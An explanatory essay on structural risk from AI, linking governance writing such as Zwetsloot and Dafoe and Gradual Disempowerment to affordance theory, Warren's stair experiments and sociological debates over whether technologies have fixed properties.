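# Affordances, technological mediation and the structural effects of AI

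## How AI is said to change incentives

Structural risk from artificial intelligence is the risk of harm that arises because AI changes the environment and incentives under which people and organisations make decisions. Such harm can occur without anyone misusing a system or any system malfunctioning. The idea comes from AI governance, the field that studies how institutions should handle the technology, and is usually applied to large-scale problems such as arms races, market concentration and the displacement of workers. Writers on structural risk have said much more about which harms to expect than about how software changes the incentives of firms and governments.

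Two older bodies of theory address a similar question. Affordance theory, which grew out of the psychologist James Gibson's work on perception, studies the actions that an environment or artefact makes possible for a particular actor. Postphenomenology, a school in the philosophy of technology, studies technological mediation, which is how using a technology shapes what people perceive and do, and so their relation to the world. Both hold that technologies make some actions easy and others hard but do not determine what people choose. Neither was developed to explain markets or arms races, and how much either helps to explain these is an open question.

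### The last step in the chain

Discussions of how AI changes incentives usually start with *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) for the national-security site Lawfare. It criticized the way analysts then divided the dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant using AI unethically, such as faking a video for political ends. Accidents were cases where a system behaved in ways its makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain before the harm, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then concentrates on the same step, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous tools and punishment for culprits. They argued that the chain is often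 much longer, so governments could intervene in many more places.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the European railway system before the First World War. According to a prominent account of the war's origins, the railways' interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. This is said to have made the war, which many scholars attribute to defensive decisions and uncertainty, larger and more likely, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered. The case therefore shows what a structural cause would look like, but it is weak evidence that technologies often act as one.

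To find such causes, they propose asking five things about a new technology:

- Does it make defensive and offensive actions overlap, so that others can no longer tell an aggressor from a state protecting itself?
- Does it produce capabilities with both civilian and harmful uses that spread easily?
- Does it increase uncertainty or misunderstanding?
- Does it open new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance?
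- Does it make competition look more like a contest in which the winner takes everything?

The question about capabilities that spread concerns what actors can do. Those about aggression and uncertainty concern what actors can see, and the last two concern which actions benefit them.

The misuse and accident perspectives each focus on one agent, a malicious user or a careless engineer, whose better behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

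They apply the idea in two directions. AI can change structure, as when better tracking of submarines and missiles makes a nuclear deterrent look vulnerable and so presses even defensive states to strike early. Structure can also change what people do with AI. Their example is a self-driving Uber car that killed someone in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressed to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More skilful engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

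Showing that incentives shape AI requires different evidence from showing that AI shapes incentives. The Uber investigation traced a decision about an AI system to existing incentives, which is easier to document because the people involved leave records. The claim that AI itself creates new incentives is bolder, and in 2019 the examples for it, including deterrence, were mostly hypothetical scenarios.

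### What later writers made of it

Dafoe also co-wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), the safety plan that Google DeepMind published six years later. The paper lists structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. It turns the one-agent test into a definition, describing structural risks as harms from dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. It gives only "Incentives, culture, etc." as drivers of the risk. It then leaves structural risks out of the plan, because each tends to need its own remedy and many call for new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply alone.

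*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of how AI changes incentives. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of output, and the share paid for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI systems become better than people at working and making decisions, economies, states and cultures will depend less on people. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that give it up. Firms and individuals also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes it more likely that machines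 will.

This account combines two processes. In one, managers delegate because they see that it is advantageous. In the other, managers who refuse go out of business and those who delegate remain. According to the executive summary, those who resist the pressures "will eventually be displaced by those who do not." The second process would work even if no manager changed her mind, so evidence of how people respond to AI tools does not test it.

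Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, focuses more on fragility than on incentives. Her "accumulative" hypothesis holds that smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken the resilience of society's systems until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In the contrasting "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes catastrophe abruptly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both her scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues on the question of mechanisms.

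Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, gives the fullest classification of structural risks. He separates risks that begin in existing structures, such as developers' norms of open release, from risks that begin with an AI system, such as the effect of content-ranking algorithms on politics. Harmful feedback loops are a third class. His example is the technological race between the United States and China. Distrust led to American limits on chip exports, which encouraged a black market and faster Chinese chip-making. Kilian names trust, power and incentives as the forces that drive structural risks, but he also includes incentive structures in his definition of structural risk, so they are both a cause and part of what is to be explained. Much of his evidence about content-ranking algorithms is what is "widely believed" about social media's part in the Brexit referendum and the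 2016 American election.

The broader idea is now common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunction and "systemic risks", which come from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The Uber half of the argument also has a later counterpart in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which compares AI companies with the organisations behind three technological disasters. It concludes that a company can complete all its safety processes and still drift towards failure, because the drift happens through those processes.

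### A category with vague edges

The term "structural risk" is used in so many ways that it may not refer to anything definite. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats structure primarily as a perspective, a way of looking at a risk by asking which incentives make even competent and well-meaning actors more likely to do harmful things. One can look at any risk that way, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much a given risk owes to incentives, or how far changing those incentives would reduce it. Clarke and Whittlestone warn that if structural risk is treated as a category, its boundaries will be vague.

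The machine-learning researcher David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, applied the category broadly in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), arguing that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "Like climate change." Commenters on his post disagreed about what "accident" means. One took it to imply that nobody was negligent, while Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind plan, took it to imply blame, as when people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and hold Boeing responsible. A co-author of the *Clarifications* came to think the terminology was mostly a needless abstraction. He wrote in the comments that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often a mixture of all three, and that it is unclear what it would mean to say that a case is "mostly" one of them.

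The one-agent test does not reliably identify structural harms, because it measures how far a harm would persist if a given actor behaved differently, and the result depends on which actor one picks. If fifty people are each able and willing to use the same system for fraud, stopping one of them leaves the risk about the same, even though all fifty act with malice. If a single company runs the platform on which millions of people trade, it can change what is profitable for all of them by altering one feature. One agent's behaviour then makes an enormous difference, although the harm reaches people through their incentives.

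These objections are serious for anyone who wants to count structural risks or divide a research budget among types of risk, but they are less of a problem for causal claims about particular cases. The question of whether AI has changed the incentives of insurers, newspapers or navies has an answer, whatever we call the resulting danger.

### What a causal mechanism has to supply

A causal mechanism is the chain of steps by which a cause brings about an effect. Kilian draws a diagram in which arrows with plus and minus signs connect the forces. For example, race dynamics raise the chance of conflict, and disinformation lowers trust. The arrows show whether one force raises or lowers another, but not the steps in between. Without those steps, it is hard to say when the effect would fail to appear or where to interrupt the process.

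Sociologists have a standard scheme, drawn by James Coleman, for explaining how one condition of society leads to another through the individuals who face it and what they do. In *Social Mechanisms*, Hedström and Swedberg (1998) give each of its three steps its own type of mechanism: situational, action-formation and transformational. Applied to technology, the scheme has three links. In the *situation* link, a technology changes what actors can do or see. In the *action* link, actors respond. In the *aggregation* link, their responses change conditions for everyone, including people who never used the technology.

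The actors need not be individual people. Sociologists of this school tend to want every explanation to pass through individuals, which critics find too strict. *Mechanisms according to analytical sociology* (2017) argues that organisations depend on individuals for their existence but still have stable causal properties of their own, which an explanation may invoke. This matters for structural risk because the actors in the stories above are mostly firms and states.

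For example, an accounting firm gives its twenty employees phones that receive work email. The situation link is that an employee can now read and answer an eight o'clock message at dinner, when before it would have waited until morning. The action link is that twelve of the twenty do reply, some because they are keen and some because an unanswered message bothers them. The aggregation link is the combined effect of these replies. After a few months, clients expect evening answers from everybody, and the partner who hands out the best accounts has noticed who is prompt. Not replying now puts the other eight at a disadvantage, which gives them an incentive to reply that they didn't have before.

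The phones worked perfectly and nobody misused them. If one of the twelve goes back to ignoring her phone after six, clients will still expect replies and she will be worse off. If all twenty end up replying and none would gain by stopping alone, the office has reached what is called an equilibrium. A server that held all mail until eight in the morning would let everyone stop at the same time.

If the partners had told clients on the first day that evening mail would wait, the same phones and the same twelve keen employees might have produced no pressure. Knowing what the phones made possible and how many people replied was therefore not enough to predict whether the pressure would develop. The aggregation gap is this missing step between showing that a design changes what individuals do and showing that it changes incentives across a population.

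### What can be done and what pays

The example also shows the difference between affordances and incentives, which writers on technology often conflate. Psychologists and designers have competing definitions of an affordance, but here it means an action that an environment or artefact makes possible for a particular actor. An incentive is what an actor stands to gain from an action, given what others do. The phones brought a new affordance the day they arrived, but the new incentive came months later and depended on clients, colleagues and a partner with accounts to distribute.

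An affordance and an incentive can each exist without the other. Evening replies were possible for a while before people had an incentive to send them. A navy would gain a great deal from knowing where every hostile submarine is, whether or not any sensor can find them. In Kulveit and colleagues' account of firms, a company acquires an affordance when an AI system becomes good enough to choose its suppliers, but it comes under competitive pressure only once rivals have delegated that choice and undercut it.

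One complication is that AI can change incentives just by lowering costs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention that AI may erode privacy by making data easier to collect, distribute and monetise. A firm that could always have compiled customer profiles by hand may find that doing so is worthwhile once the price drops, even if no one else has changed their behaviour. Lower costs alone do not create the self-reinforcing pressure in the railway and race examples, where each actor's best move shifts because the others have moved. Theories of affordance most directly address what a technology makes possible and how easy it makes it. Whether they also explain self-reinforcing pressure depends on the aggregation link.

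### Which links a study can reach

Evidence is also hardest to get for the aggregation link. Suppose a researcher gives phones to ten of the twenty accountants, chosen at random, to learn what the phones do. Comparing the two groups' evening replies clearly shows the effects on the situation and action links, but not on aggregation, because the clients' new expectation falls on all twenty accountants and so doesn't show up as a difference between the groups. Worse, if the ten without phones start staying late at their desks to keep up, the difference between the groups shrinks, and the phones appear to matter less than they do. When one actor's use of a technology changes things for others, the effect is called a spillover. Detecting it requires comparing whole offices, some with phones and some without, for long enough for expectations to form.

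Most experiments on technology randomise individuals, for good practical reasons, so they don't show how individual effects combine to change conditions for everyone. Laboratory studies of perception and interviews with users have the same limitation or a greater one. Formal models do cover aggregation, but they derive it from assumptions about payoffs that researchers have to check separately. Data on entire markets record the changed conditions, but much else was changing at the same time, and a technology that spreads through a whole economy within a few years leaves no unaffected economy for comparison.

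Published judgements differ on how much structural harm has already occurred. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that software agents can call on, describes the structural risks of agents as "mostly theoretical". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the deployment of general-purpose AI is already affecting labour markets and information ecosystems. Both can be right, since agents are only one kind of AI system and a recent one. But a measured effect on a labour market does not by itself show that incentives have changed. Firms that hire fewer junior staff may be responding to what AI tools can do, to rivals who adopted them first, or to interest rates, and only the response to rivals reflects the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

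## Perception experiments: what an affordance is

James Gibson made up the noun "affordance" from the verb "to afford". In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, he defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". For example, ground that is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough affords support, meaning that an animal can stand on it. Physicists could measure all four properties, but whether they provide support depends on the animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. Similarly, an adult can sit on a ledge at knee height, but a toddler would have to climb it.

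Gibson wrote that an affordance "points both ways, to the environment and to the observer." But whether a particular toddler can sit on a particular ledge is a matter of fact, not opinion, even when she doesn't want to sit. On his account, a person's needs affect whether she notices an affordance, but not whether it exists.

Gibson also claimed that people perceive affordances directly. He thought the light reaching the eye already has enough structure to specify what a person can do. When someone walks towards a wall, for example, its texture expands in her view at an explosive rate just before she hits it. He opposed theories in which the eyes deliver bare sensations of colour and shape and the mind adds meaning from memory. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1981. They granted that direct perception would be possible if laws tied affordances to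 patterns in light, but they doubted that psychology could rest on such laws. Turvey, Shaw and colleagues defended the laws in a long reply. The question matters for technology because much of what software can do leaves no pattern in light.

### Stairs and legs

Warren's *Perceiving affordances* (1984) made the idea measurable with three experiments on climbing stairs. In the best-known one, described in the 2018 review *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, Warren divided participants into a short group and a tall group and asked them to judge whether they could climb steps of different heights. He then found each person's critical step, the height they judged climbable half the time. Tall people accepted higher steps, but the difference between the groups disappeared when Warren divided each critical height by the person's leg length. The limit for both groups was about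 0.88 of leg length.

He derived the limit from a simple model of the body:

critical step height = leg length + upper leg length − lower leg length

When a climber stands on one straight leg, her hip is one leg length above the floor. If she raises the other thigh as far as it will go, that knee is above the hip by the length of the upper leg, and the shin hangs down from there. The raised foot's height is therefore the leg length plus the upper leg minus the lower leg. If the leg is the sum of its two parts, this equals twice the upper leg, or 0.88 of leg length when the upper leg makes up 44% of the whole. According to Snapp-Childs and Bingham (2009), Warren thought the ratio held for both short and tall adults because their legs have the same proportions.

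They also report that the best riser, the one people preferred by eye and climbed with the least energy, was about a quarter of leg length. Warren calculated leg length by subtracting sitting height from standing height, according to *Climbability*, a page from the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center. For two invented people the sums come out like this:

| | Shorter person | Taller person |
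|---|---|---|
| Standing height | 160 cm | 190 cm |
| Sitting height | 84 cm | 98 cm |
| Leg length | 76 cm | 92 cm |
| Highest climbable step (0.88 of leg) | 67 cm | 81 cm |
| Easiest step (0.25 of leg) | 19 cm | 23 cm |

A 74 cm ledge is 0.97 of the shorter person's leg length and 0.80 of the taller person's, so it affords climbing only to the taller person. The shorter person can climb steps up to about 67 cm, but they take more effort as they rise above her preferred height of about 19 cm. An AI tool can likewise change what a person can do or how much effort it takes.

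The 0.88 figure describes what people judged from photographs of stairs, and a judged limit need not be a real one. Researchers who want the real limit have to make people perform the action, and Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, point out that they have drawn the line in very different places. Some take the best a person ever manages, others the point where she succeeds on 50%, 67% or 75% of trials. Franchak and Adolph propose dropping the line and plotting the chance of success at every size. They fitted a cumulative normal curve to people walking through doorways without turning their shoulders:

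P(success at width w) = Φ((w − μ) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is the width at which a person succeeds half the time, and σ is how much their performance varies from trial to trial. For a narrow-shouldered woman, μ was 46.6 cm and σ was 0.7 cm, and for a broad-shouldered man, they were 55.2 cm and 1.4 cm. She can therefore walk straight through a 50 cm doorway practically every time, while he practically never can. At 55 cm, he succeeds on slightly under half his attempts.

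Affordances also change with a person's size and skill, even when the environment stays the same. Franchak and Adolph measured one woman week by week through pregnancy, and the narrowest opening she could squeeze through grew with her torso and shrank again after the birth. In data on 178 infants walking down slopes, walking experience was a better predictor than age of the steepest slope a child could manage.

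### Property or relation

Psychologists who accept all these results still disagree about what kind of thing they have measured. *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a psychology blog post rereading the chapter, notes that researchers continue to argue a lot about what affordances are and how they work. In 1992, Michael Turvey treated them as dispositions of the environment, like the solubility of salt. Salt is soluble even when it is dry, and a step is likewise climbable even when nobody is near it. An animal with matching abilities brings out this disposition. In 2003, Anthony Chemero argued that affordances are relations between features of an animal and features of its situation, so neither the step nor the climber has an affordance alone.

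Malo and Prié, in *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances* (2024), describe what each view struggles to explain. If affordances are dispositions, we need an account of how people perceive a disposition that nothing has triggered. If they are relations that depend on abilities, it is hard to see how anyone learns a new ability, since the learner would not perceive the affordance until she could already perform the action. Chemero himself has proposed, with Edward Baggs, that the dispositional reading suits a species in general and the relational reading suits a particular individual.

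Warren's ratio fits both views equally well, so the stair experiments can't decide between them. The views differ when people's abilities change but the objects do not. Suppose a firm's spreadsheet program includes an AI model that can write working macros, but for a year nobody there knows how to ask for one. Then a trainee learns how and shows the others. On Turvey's view, the program afforded this all along and the firm only lacked people with the matching skill, whereas on Chemero's view, the affordance came into being with the skill. Someone testing a product on a typical user before release will find Turvey's view convenient, while someone trying to explain why behaviour shifted a year after release will probably prefer Chemero's. On both views, a list of the program's functions doesn't fully describe what it affords, because it leaves out who is using the program.

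### From doors to text boxes

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman brought the idea to designers in his 1988 book *The Psychology of Everyday Things*, which examines why people push doors that they should pull. People see a flat plate on a door as something to push and a handle as something to pull. Norman was interested in what users perceive they can do, which matters more to a designer than what is physically possible. Designers adopted the word and began to say they had "added an affordance" when they had drawn an icon. Norman objected that a touch-sensitive screen affords touching all over, whatever is drawn on it. He later introduced the term "signifier" for any perceptible sign of what someone can do and where, such as a button drawn on the screen.

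William Gaver's 1991 paper *Technology Affordances* had already distinguished whether an action is possible from whether the user can perceive information suggesting that it is. An affordance is perceptible when both are true. It is hidden when the action is possible but nothing indicates it, and false when something indicates an action that is not possible. When the action is impossible and nothing suggests it, users correctly do not attempt it.

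Two of Gibson's examples fit this scheme. A clean, closed glass door looks like an open doorway, and someone who walks into it has acted on a false affordance of passage. In the "visual cliff" experiments of Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk, a strong sheet of glass extended over a drop. Many crawling infants patted the glass but still would not venture onto it. The glass would have held them, so it offered support that was hidden from sight.

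An assistant built into an office email program might have a text box and a button labelled "Summarise". The button works, so summarising is a perceptible affordance. The assistant can also search every shared folder in the company, including one with salary data that somebody forgot to restrict. Nothing on the screen indicates this, so for most employees it is a hidden affordance. When an employee types "remind me on Friday", the assistant answers "Done", but it has no connection to the calendar. The reminder is a false affordance, which she discovers when none arrives on Friday. The assistant also cannot book meeting rooms, and nobody tries to use it for that because nothing suggests it can.

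The text box makes this interface harder to classify than a door. It affords typing any sentence, and it looks the same whether or not the assistant can carry out the request, so Gaver's categories apply to each request separately. Reliability complicates things further. If the assistant summarises short threads correctly nearly always and long legal threads half the time, its performance follows a curve of the kind Franchak and Adolph fitted to doorways. But a person approaching a doorway can see its width and knows from experience how wide her shoulders are, while a user can't see how difficult a legal thread is for a language model.

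An interface can therefore change what people see they can do without changing what they can actually do. If one employee finds the salary folder and tells her colleagues, the situation changes for all of them even though the software stays the same.

### When a possible action becomes a reason

Knowing that an action is possible doesn't explain why someone performs it. In *Can affordances be reasons?*, Starzak and Schlicht (2023) approach this problem through three roles that philosophers give to reasons: explaining why someone acted, motivating her, and justifying what she did. They side with philosophers who hold that reasons are facts, not mental states. On this view, someone's reason for going to the fridge is the fact that there is a drink in it. An affordance can also be a fact, about a person and her surroundings together, so it is a candidate for all three roles.

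Justification is the easiest, because once someone names a moral or practical standard, we can ask whether an available action meets it. Explanation is harder. "It did that because it could" may be enough to explain what a bacterium with one or two options does. But a person in an office has hundreds of possible actions at any moment, and the fact that one of them was possible doesn't explain why she chose it over the rest. Starzak and Schlicht call this the problem of affordance selection and think it is unsolved.

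Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein, philosophers of embodied cognition, suggest that some affordances "solicit" action. A glass of water on a desk is drinkable all day but becomes inviting when its owner is thirsty. Starzak and Schlicht accept the distinction but think it leaves the agent too passive, as if the object pulled the action out of her, and they say nobody has explained how this pull works. Many of the concerns that guide people are also social or political. An American mailbox and a litter bin permit much the same physical actions, but only someone who knows about the postal system will put a letter in the right one. Whether this counts against Gibson is disputed.

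They do not conclude that people must consciously weigh their reasons. A footballer who dribbles to the left of a defender acts for a reason without stopping to consider it. They propose that it is enough for the habits and background attitudes behind the action to be her own, and for her to be able to give the reason if asked. They also suggest that learning matters, since an agent who repeats what worked and drops what didn't is in some sense evaluating her options. They present these ideas as the outline of a research programme.

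*Does perceived steepness deter stair climbing when an alternative is available?* provides some evidence on selection from pedestrians in a shopping mall who could take either the stairs or an escalator. Ordinary public stairs are far below Warren's limit, so nearly all of these people could have climbed. Researchers asked 229 of them, some who had climbed and some who had taken the escalator, to estimate the steepness of a life-sized image of the stairs. Those who had avoided the stairs judged them steeper, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences. This suggests that people's choices depend on how steep the stairs look, and not only on whether they can climb them. But the pedestrians gave their estimates after choosing, and some may have exaggerated the slope to excuse taking the escalator.

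When someone is thirsty or has tired legs, her own concern turns a possible action into a reason to act. For the more reluctant accountants with work phones, the concern came from their clients, and a theory of what phones afford does not explain why the clients' expectations changed.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Malo and Prié complain that empirical research on affordances is "sparse" and out of step with the theory. They trace this to Gibson, who gave no method for identifying an affordance, so each group of researchers devised its own. Their review lists dozens of studies, but they find a lack of results that build on one another and could settle a dispute such as the one between Turvey and Chemero. They also say that theorists rarely look for data, and that the classic experiments, often repeated with small changes, have hardly altered the theory.

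The existing work can be divided into two kinds. Classic laboratory studies follow Warren and test one bodily action at a time, usually with a yes-or-no answer. In newer studies, researchers observe people in everyday settings and ask about their experience, which brings in culture and personal concerns but makes it difficult to isolate a cause. These newer studies often have few participants. Researchers in one study interviewed 14 patients about how their world had changed after deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and those in another watched two groups of nine people prepare a talk, one in a normal office and the other in an art installation that replaced it.

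Within its limits, the laboratory work is good evidence for the situation link. Experimenters can alter an object or a body and measure how the perceived options change. In a 2016 study, firefighters wearing gear that changed their dimensions overestimated their ability to get past obstacles, and experienced firefighters made smaller errors. People can evidently misjudge what new equipment lets them do, and practice seems to help. But a firefighter who misjudges a gap finds out immediately, so the study gives no evidence about tools whose users discover their mistakes weeks later.

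The controls that make these experiments clean also remove most of social life. Warren showed participants photographs of stairs with nothing around them, so they had no escalator to choose instead and no companions to keep up with. The design also excluded spillovers, because one person's answer or climb does not change the height of the steps for the next person.

Gibson thought his theory extended to society. He wrote that "behavior affords behavior", that economic and political behaviour depend on perceiving what other people afford, and that what a buyer affords a seller cannot be separated from what the seller affords the buyer. He also observed that humans had made life harder for most other animals by altering the environment to make their own lives easier. He offered these as consequences of the theory and reported no experiments on them.

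Later researchers have studied affordances between people, mostly in sport. Malo and Prié cite work on basketball in which the defender's position determines whether the attacker has an opening to shoot or drive towards the basket, and a review of competitive sport in which an opponent's presence changes how athletes pace themselves. In these studies, one person's behaviour changes another's options. These changes happen within seconds or minutes, among a few players, and a basket is worth the same number of points regardless of how many people decide to shoot.

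## Case studies read two ways: do technologies have fixed properties?

Anyone could measure the height of the steps in Warren's experiments. Sociologists have disagreed for decades about whether a computer or a telephone has properties as fixed as that. Most wanted to avoid technological determinism, the view that a technology's features dictate its social effects. Many turned to social constructivism, which holds that people's understanding of a technology shapes what it is and does. Some then took up affordances as a middle position. In much of the argument since, one side has reinterpreted cases the other had published.

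### The lead that did not fit

The sociologist Steve Woolgar spent eighteen months as a participant observer at a microcomputer manufacturer. In a chapter of Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991), he proposed thinking of a machine as a text. Its makers write it and its users read it, so what the machine can do is, at least in principle, open to interpretation. Woolgar presented this as a metaphor to explore and had "no wish to insist that machines actually are texts." He also argued that the company "configured" its users, meaning it defined who they were and limited what they could do. *Reconfiguring the user*, a later ethnography of software development, found that users and the designers' own organisations also configured the designers.

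Woolgar and Keith Grint developed the metaphor in *The Machine at Work* (1997). *Ghouls in the machine*, a review in Times Higher Education, called their account of computer development "a powerful rebuttal of essentialism", the belief that technologies have inherent properties with effects of their own.

The most disputed case is a usability trial, a session in which a company watches someone try out its product. Ruth had to connect a printer to a new educational computer while members of the design team watched and filmed her. She read the manual and examined the machine but could not see where the plug went. "I must be extremely thick," she said (transcript reprinted in Bloomfield, Latham and Vurdubakis, 2009, *When is an Affordance?*). She asked Nina, one of the observers, for help. Nina and her colleagues found that the task was impossible, because Ruth's lead belonged to an earlier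 model and would not fit the new socket. Ruth was relieved, and Nina said the team had been silly to ask her to do it.

Grint and Woolgar explain the episode as a problem of reading. Ruth tried and failed to reconcile the manual's instructions with what she could see on the machine. They emphasise identity and authority. Nina's team were insiders who could speak for the machine, while Ruth was an outsider who knew little about it.

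Hutchby (2001), in *Technologies, Texts and Affordances*, reinterprets this and other constructivist cases to argue that artefacts constrain people as well as enable them. On his account, Ruth was dealing with an array of affordances rather than a text. She knew from years of plugging things in that the socket would accept a connector of a similar shape. She failed because the connector and socket were incompatible. People can interpret a machine in many ways, but its material affordances limit which interpretations will work.

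A more confident user would not have been able to make the same lead fit, but Ruth would probably have managed the task with the right lead, even in front of the same observers. Hutchby therefore better explains why the connection failed. But his account does not explain why Ruth blamed herself or kept looking for a socket that was not there.

Bloomfield, Latham and Vurdubakis (2010), in *Bodies, Technologies and Action Possibilities*, the published version of their paper, accept that any explanation must include the missing socket but deny that this is enough. Ruth kept searching because people who knew the machine had assured her that the socket existed. Bloomfield et al. compare her to the subjects of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, who doubted themselves when others disagreed. The trial also seems to have ruled out looking for another lead, which is what most people would do in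 an office.

### Whether an affordance explains anything

Brian Rappert replied to Hutchby in 2003. Bloomfield and colleagues credit him with the point that sociologists should treat affordances as topics for analysis, and add that affordances should not serve as "bottom-line explanations". Such explanations risk being circular. If a researcher infers from people's use of a device that it affords that use, the affordance can't then explain why they use it that way.

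Hutchby's (2003) response, *Affordances and the analysis of technologically mediated interaction*, defended the concept. Bloomfield and colleagues report that he called it a much-needed corrective to research that gives priority to how people represent technologies. They object that he assumes the artefact comes before its representation, although an architect's plan comes before the building and determines what the builders make. This is true of design, but once a wall is built, it blocks tenants regardless of the plan.

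Hutchby's account of the telephone runs a real risk of circularity. Some of the telephone's early developers expected people to pick up the handset and listen to music, an episode that Grint and Woolgar also discuss. In *Communicative affordances and participation frameworks in mediated interaction*, Hutchby (2014) writes that users were more drawn to the telephone's affordance of intimate conversation at a distance. But a line that carries speech can also carry music, so the telephone afforded both uses, and its affordances alone do not explain why conversation became the main one.

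His example of the microphone is stronger. Music-hall singers had to be loud, whereas radio singers could croon, because crooning to a large audience requires amplification. The claim is that the microphone was necessary for this, not that it made anyone croon, so a historian could refute it by finding a singer who crooned to a full music hall without one.

In the same article, Hutchby calls affordances "both functional and relational", since one object can offer different things in different contexts. This description is closer to his critics' view than his earlier statement that artefacts "possess" affordances because of their materiality.

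### A spacecraft and a kitchen

Bloomfield and colleagues object mainly to that word "possess". They discuss the postbox, one of Gibson's examples. If the postal service closed, the box would keep its slot and shape, but nobody could send a letter by putting it inside. The affordance lasts only while people keep writing, collecting and delivering letters.

They also compare Ruth's failure with a successful attempt to connect mismatched parts. When the command module of Apollo 13 malfunctioned in 1970, the three astronauts took refuge in the lunar module. Its carbon dioxide filters lasted about 40 person-hours each, or some 13 hours for a crew of three. The command module had spare filters, but they were square and the lunar module's sockets were round. Engineers on the ground worked out how to join them with suit hoses, cardboard covers from manuals, plastic bags and duct tape, and radioed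 the instructions to the crew.

This case supports both sides. Reinterpreting the square filter would not have made it fit the round socket, so the engineers had to build something. Yet anyone who examined only the filter and the socket would have concluded that the astronauts could not use them together. They could, because they had the other materials and a team on the ground had time to experiment.

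The paper's own fieldwork followed a charity's scheme in north-west England that gave reconditioned computers to housebound disabled people so that they could use the internet. Yvonne Latham helped install the machines and later went back to see how people were using them. Jim, a man in his early sixties with cerebral palsy, received a computer with an industrial plug that did not fit his kitchen socket. Unlike the people running Ruth's trial, the scheme's coordinator changed the plug, using a screwdriver and a knife and worrying aloud about safety.

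Nine months later, Jim had a shelf that his wheelchair could reach. His support worker had wedged the keyboard up with a piece of wood and Blu-Tack so that Jim could see the keys. Jim had also learned to use an ordinary mouse, which surprised Latham and the support worker, and the special one had been returned. But he still had no internet connection, which the scheme was meant to provide. He had trouble reading, and his support worker feared that he would click on sites "that should be avoided".

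Other members had similar problems. Linda, who has severe multiple sclerosis, had typed on her computer until she received a new wheelchair with no tray for the keyboard. Her broadband equipment sat behind an armchair because her volunteer had left the scheme before installing it. Ron, who is quadriplegic, could control his computer by voice if somebody wheeled it into position, switched it on and put the headset on him.

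Linda's computer had not changed, yet a missing tray was enough to stop her from using it. Her case is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a computer simply possesses the affordance of typing. But the fieldwork also supports Hutchby, because most of the obstacles were physical and so were the remedies. Jim, for example, needed a shelf at the right height, and changing how people understood the computer would not have replaced it.

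The study describes a handful of people and has no comparison group, so it can't show how often such arrangements break down. But it does reveal arrangements that other users never notice because the world already suits them. Most people who buy a computer, for example, already have a desk, a matching socket and hands that can use the keyboard.

Some affordances may look fixed because the knowledge they depend on is so widely shared. Schulz-Schaeffer's *Affordance, Role, and Script as Complementary Concepts of Artefact-User Interaction* cites an observation by the sociologist Harry Collins about pinball machines. An early machine had instructions for working the coin slide, raising the ball and releasing the plunger, while one from the 1980s had little more than an instruction to insert a coin, because by then everybody knew the rest. Schulz-Schaeffer suggests keeping the word "affordance"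 for possibilities that arise when common technical features combine with knowledge that a large population takes for granted. *Affordances in HCI*, a paper on human-computer interaction, similarly defines technology affordances as possibilities for action mediated by cultural means. On both accounts, an affordance can be stable for millions of people without being inherent in the object.

### Moses's bridges

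The political theorist Langdon Winner gave the most famous example of politics built into a physical structure in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* He wrote that Robert Moses, who planned much of New York's road network, had ordered unusually low overpasses on Long Island's parkways so that buses could not pass under them. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who were more likely to depend on buses, would struggle to reach Jones Beach, the public park that Moses had built. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses. If the story is true, the effects of Moses's prejudice lasted for decades without any further decision by anyone.

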